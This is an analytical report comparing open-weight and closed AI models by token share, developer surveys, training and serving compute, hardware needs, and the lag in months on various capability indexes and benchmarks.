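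A rise in tokens can also come from a small number of heavy users. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) notes that only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production in June, when such models had 29% of the tokens. Tokens can also rise because customers are trying a new model or using a free one. Tunguz found that tokens jump when developers release new open models, and free versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and MiniMax M3 were both in OpenRouter's weekly top ten in early September. An analyst looking for lasting change should check whether the gain remains a few months after a launch and shows up in paid traffic.

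### Asking developers

Surveys can reach people whose use no router records. Mozilla's 2026 survey, run with the research firm SlashData, found that 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones. This includes 50% who used both, while 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones. If each developer counts once for each kind of model they use, the open share is 79/150, or 53%. Developers used open models for an average of 5.1 purposes and closed ones for 4.6, so counting purposes instead raises the open share to 55%.

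Both results are far below the 78% on OpenRouter and far above open models' share of spending. The survey's percentages do not reflect how much each person uses a model, so a student who tries one once can count as much as an engineer whose agents use billions of tokens a day. The survey also covers only developers, so it leaves out the many people who use AI through a chatbot and never choose a model.

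Using a model is also different from relying on it. In Mozilla's survey of 954 professional developers, open models reached production (a live product or service) 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Larger companies were better at getting closed models into production but no better with open ones. Mozilla concludes that the obstacle is a lack of good tools for running open models, not the models' capability or companies' budgets. The survey supports the point about capability, since only 17% of respondents named poor model performance as a challenge. The point about budgets is harder to accept, because the most common complaint, at 27%, was the high cost of infrastructure or computing. Security and compliance followed at 26%, maintenance at 24% and deployment at 23%. Companies that use closed models pay the models' developers to handle most of these problems.

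## Weighting models by computing power

Open-weight models handle most of the tokens on OpenRouter, but they were trained with far less computing power than the leading closed models. "Computing power" can mean three quantities, and how open the ecosystem looks depends on which one is measured. Training compute is used once, before release. Serving compute is the total number of operations used to answer people's requests, so it grows for as long as anyone uses the model. The hardware needed to run one copy depends mainly on how much memory the weights take up.

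### How Epoch AI estimates training compute

Many developers do not publish their training compute, so researchers have to estimate it. As Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains, its staff prefer to count the operations from a model's size and training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A model performs about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to process one token. In training, calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

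The formula counts only active parameters because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use a small part of the network for each token. Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters but activates 32 billion for each token, and Moonshot AI trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to InfoQ's *Kimi's K2 Opensource Language Model Supports Dynamic Resource Availability and New Optimizer* (2025). The formula gives 6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 15.5 × 10¹², or about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total number of parameters would wrongly give 9.7 × 10²⁵, more than 30 times as much.

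If the developer discloses its hardware instead, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and a utilisation rate. Chips in large training runs typically reach only 30–50% of their peak speed, because they spend time waiting for data. Ten thousand chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second would do 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a hundred days at full speed, but about 2.6 to 4.3 × 10²⁵ at typical utilisation.

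Closed developers often disclose neither. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI based its estimate on Anthropic's comment that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. For some other models, it estimated compute from what models of known size had needed to reach similar benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high, probably because the method assumes typical efficiency and DeepSeek's training was unusually efficient. These estimates also can't be used to test whether compute predicts capability, because they are based on that assumption.

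Each entry has a confidence label that stands for a 90% interval. The true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the estimate for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". The label reflects the most uncertain of three values (compute, number of parameters and amount of training data), so it can make the compute figure look less certain than it is. But compute estimates can still change a lot. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.5, while its May 2026 table gives 3.8 × 10²⁶, about six times as much.

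### Ten models from 2025

The ten models below all came out in 2025, and the estimates come from the May 2026 table by Epoch AI.

| Model | Open-weight | Training compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Confidence label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | No | 500 | Speculative |
| GPT-5 | No | 66 | Speculative |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 33 | Likely |
| Qwen3-Max | No | 15 | Speculative |
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | 4.9 | Confident |
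| Qwen3-235B | Yes | 4.8 | Likely |
| GLM-4.6 | Yes | 4.4 | Likely |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Yes | 4.2 | Likely |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Yes | 4.2 | Likely |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | Yes | 4.0 | Confident |
| Sum for open models | | 26.5 | |
| Sum for all models | | 640.5 | |

Six of the ten models are open-weight, so the open share is 60% by count. By training compute, it is 26.5/640.5, or 4.1%. Grok 4 accounts for 78% of the total compute, and its figure is speculative. Without Grok 4, the open share of compute is 18.9%.

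An analyst who drops Grok 4 for that reason should also drop GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max, which have the same label. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is then the only closed model left, and the open share rises to 44.5%. That figure is misleading too, because companies with closed models also tend to keep their training details secret, so a rule that removes poorly documented models removes mostly closed ones.

It is better to keep Grok 4 and show how much its uncertainty matters. The open share would be 16.9% at the bottom of its range and 0.2% at the top. The top can be ruled out, since it would have taken about 1.8 million NVIDIA H100 chips, each doing roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at full speed for a hundred days. Grok's developer had the equivalent of about 615,000 H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

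The table also counts some compute twice. DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 share a base model, DeepSeek-V3, and Epoch AI includes the base model's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the total for each.

| Models included | Open share by count | Open share by training compute |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 60% | 4.1% |
| All ten, with DeepSeek's base counted once | 60% | 3.6% |
| Without Grok 4 | 67% | 18.9% |
| Without Grok 4, with DeepSeek's base counted once | 67% | 16.9% |
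| Without the three speculative estimates | 86% | 44.5% |

This double counting could be much more serious in a longer list. A hundred fine-tuned versions of one model would each add the full compute of their shared base to the total, although their makers might have used very little compute of their own.

Estimates for 2026 are too incomplete to update the example. Epoch AI's newer table, which runs to June 2026, gives 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2.5 and 9.7 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, both open-weight. It gives no figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Fable 5. Among the ten models in the earlier capability example, only Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 have estimates, so treating blanks as zero would give an open share of 100%. The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is more than twice that for DeepSeek-V3.2 but only about a fiftieth of that for Grok 4.

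### Why compute is a poor guide to capability

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took about 90 times as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V3.2, but DeepSeek-V3.2 scores almost 9 points higher on the ECI. Grok 4 took more than seven times as much as GPT-5 and scores lower.

Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same number of operations. Moonshot AI reports in *Kimi K3* that its newest design has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of Kimi K2. If the company's claim about its own product is right, a FLOP used on Kimi K3 counts for about 2.5 used on K2. Grok 4 may have gotten less from each operation than its competitors did. Its developer pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but some people suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had made, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

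Training models to reason has weakened the link further. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed, which can take little compute. According to Epoch AI, the base model DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scores 133 on the ECI. The first DeepSeek-R1, which adds reasoning training, took 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scores 140. About 6% more compute raised the score by nearly 7 points. Some of the compute also moves from training to use, because a reasoning model writes many more tokens before it answers.

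#### Distillation

A developer can also save compute through distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way. That is less than 1% of the tokens in Kimi K2's training data, so distillation on this scale would hardly change a model's training compute under the counting formula. The formula would also leave out the compute that went into the stronger model.

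The savings from distillation seem to be several-fold but probably not tenfold. The main evidence is OLMo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so sixfold is an upper limit on what distillation saved. Results on single benchmarks can look much better, but smaller distilled models lose more ability. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distilled models may also do better on popular benchmarks than on other work, and closed developers could prevent distillation from their best models by reserving them for selected customers.

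For these reasons, a compute-weighted share tends to understate how capable open-weight models are. But more compute still helps when methods and data are the same, and Epoch AI's essay concludes that compute is the most important factor in which companies can compete at the frontier.

### Who could build the next frontier model

Training compute is better evidence of a developer's resources than of its model's quality, but it still leaves out most R&D compute spending. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies' total spending on R&D compute with what they spent on the runs that produced their released models. Most of the money went on experiments, generating training data, and models the companies never released.

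| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

If OpenAI counts as closed and the two Chinese companies as open, the open share is about 11% of spending on final runs and 7% of all R&D spending. Counting only final runs therefore overstates the open developers' share of resources. The estimates are rough, and the three periods they cover do not match.

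Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can copy what has worked for others and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai does not. Three companies are too few to establish how much cheaper it is to catch up than to lead.

Chip stocks more directly measure who could train a very large model. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents, were 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's frontier lab and 0.62 million for Grok's developer. All five keep their most capable models closed. Most leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's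 data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

These figures show that closed developers are best placed to build the next frontier model, but those developers could still release it with open weights. OpenAI and Alibaba each have both open and closed models in the ten-model table. Meta released Llama 4 with open weights and then offered its successor, Muse Spark, only as a service. One company with a million chips could change the compute-weighted share more by deciding whether to release a model's weights than the smaller open developers could by anything they do.

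### The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. However, a developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing it.

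The Act exempts developers from some duties to document a model for regulators and for companies that build on it if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters and architecture. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so a developer whose model passes the threshold has the same main duties whether or not it releases the weights.

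All four closed models in the ten-model table are above 10²⁵ FLOP, and all six open ones are below it. Some older open-weight models did pass that threshold. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had 33 models at or above it, and at least four of these, or about 12%, have downloadable weights. They are Llama 3.1-405B, Mistral Large 2, Nemotron-4 340B and Grok 2. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models also met the threshold.

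The threshold therefore does not reliably identify the most capable open-weight models. Llama 3.1-405B, with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above it and scores 129 on the ECI, while DeepSeek-V3.2 is well below it and scores 146. The advantage of using compute is that a developer can calculate it before training begins, when no benchmark score exists, and the figure does not depend on a choice of tests.

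Outsiders often cannot tell whether a model is above the threshold. The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is only 3% below it, and its "Likely" label means the true figure could be anywhere from about 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP. The number of models above any fixed threshold will also grow. In one forecast, Epoch AI expects tens to hundreds of models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030.

### Compute spent on serving

Answering requests takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. A model has therefore used as much compute answering requests as in training once it has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. For Kimi K2, that is about 46 trillion tokens. OpenRouter's customers used that many across all models in little more than a day in November 2026. The actual threshold is higher because hosts can reuse computation on text that an agent sends repeatedly.

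Serving already uses much of the industry's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving in 2025. Research and training still made up most of Anthropic's compute spending that year, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

To convert open models' share of tokens into their share of serving compute, an analyst needs to know how much compute a token takes on open and on closed models. The formula for revenue works here too, with compute per token in place of price. If open models have 78% of tokens and a closed model's token takes three times as much compute, the open share of serving compute is 0.78/(0.78 + 3 × 0.22), or 54%. The threefold ratio is hypothetical, because closed developers do not publish the size of their models. No reliable estimate of the open share of serving compute seems to exist.

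Counting operations also leaves out much of what makes serving faster. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to serve agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Hardware needed to run one copy

Training and serving compute depend on active parameters, but memory depends on all of them, because any part of the model may be needed for the next token. The minimum is:

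memory for the weights = total parameters × bytes per parameter

Moonshot AI's model card *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, with weights stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each. The weights therefore take up about 1.4 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding them takes at least 18 chips, which means three standard eight-chip servers. Kimi K2, at the same 4 bits, would need about 520 gigabytes and would just fit on one server, with some room for the text it is processing.

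Few people own such machines, but they can rent them. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume for a similar chip, 24 chips would cost $36 to $72 an hour. A company or a determined individual could afford that for a day, which matters for both misuse and ordinary business.

People with less hardware have to use weaker models. In September 2026, Mozilla compared the best scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at each level of hardware. Limiting the choice to models that run on one server lowered the best score by 10 points, and limiting it to models that run on one graphics chip (GPU) lowered it by 23. Both drops, measured on the version of the index used before October, were much larger than the 3-point gap between the best open and closed models at the time.

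As with downloads, the open share would always be 100%, so the useful figure is the score of the best model that fits on the hardware. In August 2025, the best model was gpt-oss-120b for a single H100 and gpt-oss-20b for a consumer GPU, according to an Artificial Analysis assessment that Willison (2025) quoted. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights of gpt-oss-120b take up about 60 gigabytes. The best model that fits on a given machine improves quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer GPU match the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

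## Measuring how many months open models lag

A lag in months is easier to picture than a share of tokens or FLOP, but no easier to measure. Estimates published in 2026 for the best open-weight models range from about two months to about ten, mostly because analysts chose different dates and tests. Open-weight models that fit on a consumer GPU take a year or less to catch up.

The lag can be measured on a chart with dates along the bottom and capability scores up the side. One line shows the highest score any closed model has reached by each date, and another shows the same for open-weight models. Both lines rise in steps, because a record stands until a better model comes out. The score gap is the vertical distance between the lines on one date, and the lag is the horizontal distance between them at one score.

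Suppose closed models reach a score of 140 on 1 January and 150 on 1 July, and an open-weight model reaches 140 on 1 May. The lag at a score of 140 is four months, and that figure stays fixed. On 1 August, the best open-weight model is 10 points behind the best closed model and matches the score closed models reached seven months earlier. People call both the four months and the seven months "the lag", but the first is the lag at release and the second is the lag today, which grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model arrives.

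### Epoch AI's day-by-day method

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by four months on average. It measured capability with the ECI. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers:

1. found the open-weight model with the highest score among those released by that day;
2. compared it with each earlier model that had held the overall record;
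3. found the latest date on which the record-holder was not significantly better than the open-weight model;
4. counted the days since that date.

The four months is the average of the 148 daily counts, so it is an average of the lag today.

In the third step, an earlier closed record-holder counts as "significantly" ahead of the open-weight model only if it scores higher in more than 95% of the refits of the index to resampled benchmark results. Otherwise, the open-weight model counts as having caught up.

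Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, shows how much depends on the comparison. Its best-estimate score is 151.60. These closed models set records around that level:

| Closed model | Release date | ECI score | Days before Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | 256 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.21 | 195 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 | 153 |
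| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.19 | 130 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.89 | 74 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model to reach 151.60, so the lag is 153 days. An analyst could object that Kimi K2.6 is weaker than Gemini 3 Pro and has not caught up with it, and count instead from GPT-5 Pro, the last record-holder that Kimi K2.6 beat. That gives 195 days. An analyst who missed GPT-5 Pro, which scored only 0.21 points higher than GPT-5, would count from GPT-5 and get 256 days.

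The true lag is probably between 153 and 195 days, because closed developers passed 151.60 at some point between the two releases. If their progress was steady, they passed it around 25 October, 177 days before Kimi K2.6. No released model corresponds to that date, so 153 days is the better headline figure, with 195 as the upper end of a range.

Allowing for uncertainty in the scores changes the estimated lag further. If Kimi K2.6 beat both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro in at least 5% of refits, the 5% rule would count it as level with them. GPT-5.3 Codex would then be the first closed model clearly ahead, and the lag on release day would fall from 153 days to 74.

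#### Four months or six

Epoch AI says the average lag would be six months instead of four if an open-weight model counted as catching up only when the best estimate of its score exceeded the closed model's. The published scores allow a rough calculation of this stricter lag. On each day, the lag is the time since the release of the first closed model to score higher than the best open-weight model.

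| Period in 2026 | Best open-weight model | First closed model above it | Lag on first day | Lag on last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–26 January | DeepSeek-V3.2 (146.46) | o3, 16 April 2025 | 260 days | 285 days |
| 27 January–19 April | Kimi K2.5 (148.22) | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 173 days | 255 days |
| 20 April–28 May | Kimi K2.6 (151.60) | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 153 days | 191 days |

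The lag averages 213 days, or seven months, over all 148 days. That is a month longer than Epoch AI's own figure, perhaps because of small differences in the scores or in how it dates a match.

The 5% rule favours open-weight models, especially those with few benchmark results. Their scores vary widely between refits, which makes it easier to win 5% of the refits. GLM-4.6's range covers 14 points, for example, and that of the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 covers 9. The stricter rule favours closed models. A record is the highest of many noisy scores, so it is probably a little too high by chance, and more closed models than open ones compete for it. It is reasonable to quote both figures, as a lag of four to six months.

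The average score gap of 8 points suggests a lag longer than four months. Epoch AI compares that gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Over that time the closed record rose from 150 to 159.35, or about 1.1 points a month, and at that pace 8 points would take about seven months. The four-month estimate is much shorter mainly because the 5% rule leaves out differences that could be noise, while the score gap uses the best estimates and counts every point.

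#### The October 2025 estimate

In October 2025, Epoch AI had published a lag of around three months for the period since January 2023. The more exact figure was 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3), and the average score gap was 7 points (interval 0 to 14). The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that the lag has widened, because the new figure lies well inside the old interval and the two calculations average different things. The October version averaged the horizontal distance between the two lines over all scores, so each score counted once, however long open-weight models took to pass it. The May version averaged over days, so a long wait between open releases counts for more.

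Averages over several years also hide large swings in the lag. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release. Llama 3.1-405B, released a few months after DeepSeek-V2, was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

Estimates for recent months are always provisional, because new models have few benchmark results. In October 2025, Epoch AI warned that its estimate of the current gap was probably too large, since it could not yet score gpt-oss-120b or MiniMax-M2 and expected both to beat DeepSeek-R1. By May 2026, scores showed that the estimate had been too large, but because of a Qwen model from July 2025, which scored 145.81. DeepSeek-R1 scored 142.19 and gpt-oss-120b only 140.79. The May 2026 estimate is also incomplete, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released on 24 April, had no score.

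### When the clock starts and stops

#### Lag at release and lag today

Raschka measured both kinds of lag on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, counting back from the day a developer published an open-weight model's weights to the first day that a publicly available closed model had matched or exceeded its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI published its weights on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December. Both figures compare it with the same closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, so the lag grew only because 29 more days had passed.

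Other major models were about two to six months behind at release. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 95, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Amazon's Ergo 175.

The lag at release measures how quickly open developers catch up, and the lag today measures the age of the capability people can download now. The lag today is never shorter than the lag at release. For the three models in the strict calculation above, the lag at release averages 185 days (229, 173 and 153), while the daily average is 213 days. The lag on any single day can be very misleading. It was 255 days on 19 April 2026 and 153 days on 20 April, when Kimi K2.6 came out. Headlines about the lag tend to appear just after a strong open release, when the lag is lowest.

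A new leading closed model widens the score gap immediately but doesn't change the lag. When Kimi K2.6 came out, the score gap was 6.1 points. Three days later GPT-5.5 Pro widened it to 7.8, but Kimi K2.6 still matched the best closed models from the previous November. Mozilla measured a gap of 5 ECI points on 1 September and said the gap resets with every release cycle. A policymaker who sees only the lag could miss a large jump by closed developers, and one who sees only the score gap could mistake that jump for a slowdown among open developers.

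#### Scores that open models skip or have not reached

A strong new model can pass several levels at once, and the lag differs at each. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.22 on 27 January 2026, 173 days after GPT-5 first exceeded that score. It was also the first open-weight model to reach 148, which o3-pro had reached 231 days earlier, and the first to reach 147, which o3 had reached 286 days earlier. Raschka's method uses only the top score, so it gives the shortest of these lags, while methods that record every level a model passes give longer ones.

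The lag can't yet be measured for capability levels that no open model has reached. As of 28 May 2026, 191 days after Gemini 3 Pro's release, no open-weight model with an ECI score had matched it. An estimate of how long today's closed models will stay ahead can't leave out such cases, because the average would then include only closed models that open ones had already matched. It is safer to measure how long ago closed models reached the level of today's open ones, which has a definite answer.

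#### Hosted launch and publication of weights

Developers of open-weight models sometimes offer a new model as a service before they publish its weights. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), and planned to publish the weights at the end of July. The UK's AI Security Institute planned to wait for the weights before testing the model. If Moonshot kept to that schedule, dating Kimi K3 from its launch would cut about two weeks from Raschka's 95 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro was already on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index on 27 October, eight days before its weights were public, so counting from then would give 56 days instead of 64.

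A model is closed until its developer publishes the weights, even if the developer has promised them. Mozilla handles this well by giving such models their own category in its ranking, "weights promised, not shipped". The weights' release date is the right one for measuring when people can run, keep or modify a model. For a company that only wants a cheaper hosted service, the launch date may be more relevant, and using it makes the lag shorter.

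Closed models raise the same problem. Epoch AI's table has two dates for o3: 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced it, and 16 April 2025, when customers could use the released version. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out 346 days after the announcement but only 229 days after the release. Using the earliest date for closed models and the latest for open ones gives the longest possible lag, and the reverse gives the shortest. The best rule for a lag between public models is to count from the day the closed model became available through a service to the day the open-weight model became available to download.

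#### Models that companies have not released

A closed developer can have a capable model for months before releasing it to customers. According to Cloutier and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. They also calculate that if Anthropic finished training the more recent Claude Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days passed before the public got Claude Fable 5.

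Counting from the end of training instead of release can change the lag considerably. On 3 December 2026, Amazon's Ergo was level with Fable 5, which had come out 177 days earlier by Raschka's count. If Mythos already had Fable 5's abilities in mid-February, the lag would be 291 days, or more than nine months. Raschka acknowledges that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too low because companies hold back some models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

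Whether to add this delay depends on the question. Open developers also finish training before they release, so a comparison of technical skill should move both dates back. A government may instead want to know how long it has between a capability's first appearance anywhere and its free availability. That calculation should move back only the closed date, so every lag based on public models is too short for this purpose.

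Cloutier and colleagues dispute the argument that open-weight models now catch up sooner only because Anthropic and OpenAI spend longer on safety testing than Moonshot or Z.ai. They say long delays between the end of training and release are nothing new, and their data support this. If that delay has fallen from 218 days to 114, the catch-up time would shrink even faster when counted from the end of training.

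### How the choice of tests changes the lag

The same release can have very different lags on different indexes. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) applies one version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to 324 open models, 23 of which set a new open record on release. The table compares, in months, lags at release on that index and other measures with lags calculated from Epoch AI's best-estimate scores.

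| Open-weight model | Lag on the ECI | Lag on another measure | Source of the other figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 1.1 | 2.3 | Raschka, Progress Index |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 3.4 | 9.8 | *How far behind is open-source AI?*, Intelligence Index |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 1.1 | 4.3 | Raschka, Progress Index |
| Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | 5.0 | 4.8 | Cloutier and colleagues, own set of tests |

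DeepSeek-R1's lag depends on whether it was better than o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On the ECI, R1 scores almost 4 points higher than o1-preview, so its lag is measured from the release of the full version of o1, 34 days before R1. On the Progress Index, its lag is 130 days, because a closed model had reached R1's score on the day OpenAI released o1-preview. Llama 3.1 405B is an even closer case. It scores 0.14 points above GPT-4o on the ECI, which cuts its lag from 71 days to 33.

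The 9.8-month lag for DeepSeek-V3 comes from a version of the Intelligence Index that rates it level with Claude 3 Opus, although V3 scores 6 points higher on the ECI. That version includes very hard recent tests, on which older models get low scores. The index's maker notes that the order of the weakest models is noisy, and this may also affect V3. By June 2026, the same calculation put the best open model, GLM-5.2, 3.4 months behind. That month, the online post *how far do open weights trail the frontier* redrew a similar chart with the ECI and got a noticeably different line, without the sudden drop in lag at the end.

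#### Public and private benchmarks

A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight with private questions, found that open models were four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

The analysts measured how long after a closed model first passed a benchmark threshold an open model passed the same one. The thresholds were usually 5 percentage points apart. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 passed in January 2025, so each counted as a lag of 4.3 months. They made about 110 such measurements. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

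The most likely explanation for the difference is that open developers train more directly for public tests or don't remove all the test questions from their training data. This fits Epoch AI's warning that its own estimate, based on public results, may be too low. The analysts suspect that the lag is even longer on real work, because large closed developers have more customers to learn from. For example, Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' tests, but they still prefer Fable for everyday work.

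There are reasons to think that eight to ten months is too long, however:

- Evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and some of these hosts run the models badly.
- OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which may have helped closed models pass thresholds early.
- Benchmarks tend to include more closed models than open ones, so a closed model is more likely to pass a threshold by luck.
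- Recording every threshold that a model passes gives longer lags than using only its best score.

The last two points also apply to public benchmarks, so they can't explain why the lag on private benchmarks is almost twice as long. The first two can explain part of the difference. It is safest to treat four to six months as a low estimate and eight to ten as a high one.

#### One index or many benchmarks

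A popular chart from mid-2026 showed open models' lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index shrinking steadily from the summer of 2024. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, fitted a straight line to the data and extended it. The line reached zero on 3 December 2026, about six months after Dborin wrote.

Dborin then repeated the calculation for each of 18 measures published by Artificial Analysis. The average lag across them stayed almost flat throughout the period, at just under five months. The lag in coding fell from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most of the other measures grew moderately. An index that weights coding heavily will therefore show open models catching up even if they are falling further behind on most other measures.

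The date when Dborin's forecast had the lag reaching zero has now passed, but on 3 December 2026 Raschka found that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind. Raschka used the Progress Index, a different scale from Dborin's. The result is close to the 3.4 months that *How far behind is open-source AI?* had calculated in June, so the lag on the indexes from Artificial Analysis had barely changed in half a year. Dborin meant the forecast to show how hard model quality is to measure. It also shows a problem with extrapolation, since extending the same straight line past zero would predict that open models take the lead, and the data don't show that this must happen.

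An average across benchmarks counts an obscure test as much as an important one, and the choice of tests can decide the result. Moonshot AI published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Counting wins on Moonshot's list would put Kimi K3 ahead of OpenAI's leading model and behind Anthropic's. The lag on a single skill can also be far from the average. In September 2026 Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly, and in October it found a lag of six to seven months on its cybersecurity index.

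#### Benchmarks that suit one era

Cloutier and colleagues argue that no fixed set of benchmarks can measure the lag over several years, because each test is useful only until models get nearly everything right. They divide the history of language models into three eras and choose tests and models for each. They combine four tests into one score by scaling each test so that the best result in the era is 100, then taking the average.

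In the first era, called early scaling, the tests were school mathematics, short programming exercises, trivia and multiple-choice questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Llama 2 70B scored 39.9, and no open model passed GPT-3.5 Turbo until Llama 3.1 405B reached 86 in July 2024. The reasoning era began when OpenAI released o1-preview that September. DeepSeek-R1 started only 12.1 points behind, and an updated R1 closed the gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview's release. In the current era of agents, the tests cover software engineering, web research and other long tasks. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

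They conclude that the catch-up time halves with every era. A decline is credible, but three eras are too few to show halving, especially as the catch-up time for the last one is either 4.8 or six months. The lag also depends on which closed model it is counted from. They chose Opus 4.5 because many experts think it was the first reliable agent. GPT-5 came out three and a half months earlier and scored slightly higher on the ECI, and counting from it would give Kimi K2.6 a lag of 256 days, or more than eight months.

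Measuring how long open models take to match the first model of an era also makes the lag look short. Closed developers keep improving in the meantime, so an open model can match that first model and still be well behind the frontier. The method is useful for measuring how fast a breakthrough spreads, but it doesn't measure how far behind open models are on a given day.

### Lag in task length

Unlike index points, the length of a task has a natural meaning. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR measures a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve for each AI agent that predicts the agent's chance of success from that time.

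Mozilla used METR's data to estimate that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones can, and that the horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. Those two numbers give the lag:

lag = doubling time × log₂(ratio of horizons) = 5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 5.5 × 0.80 = 4.4 months

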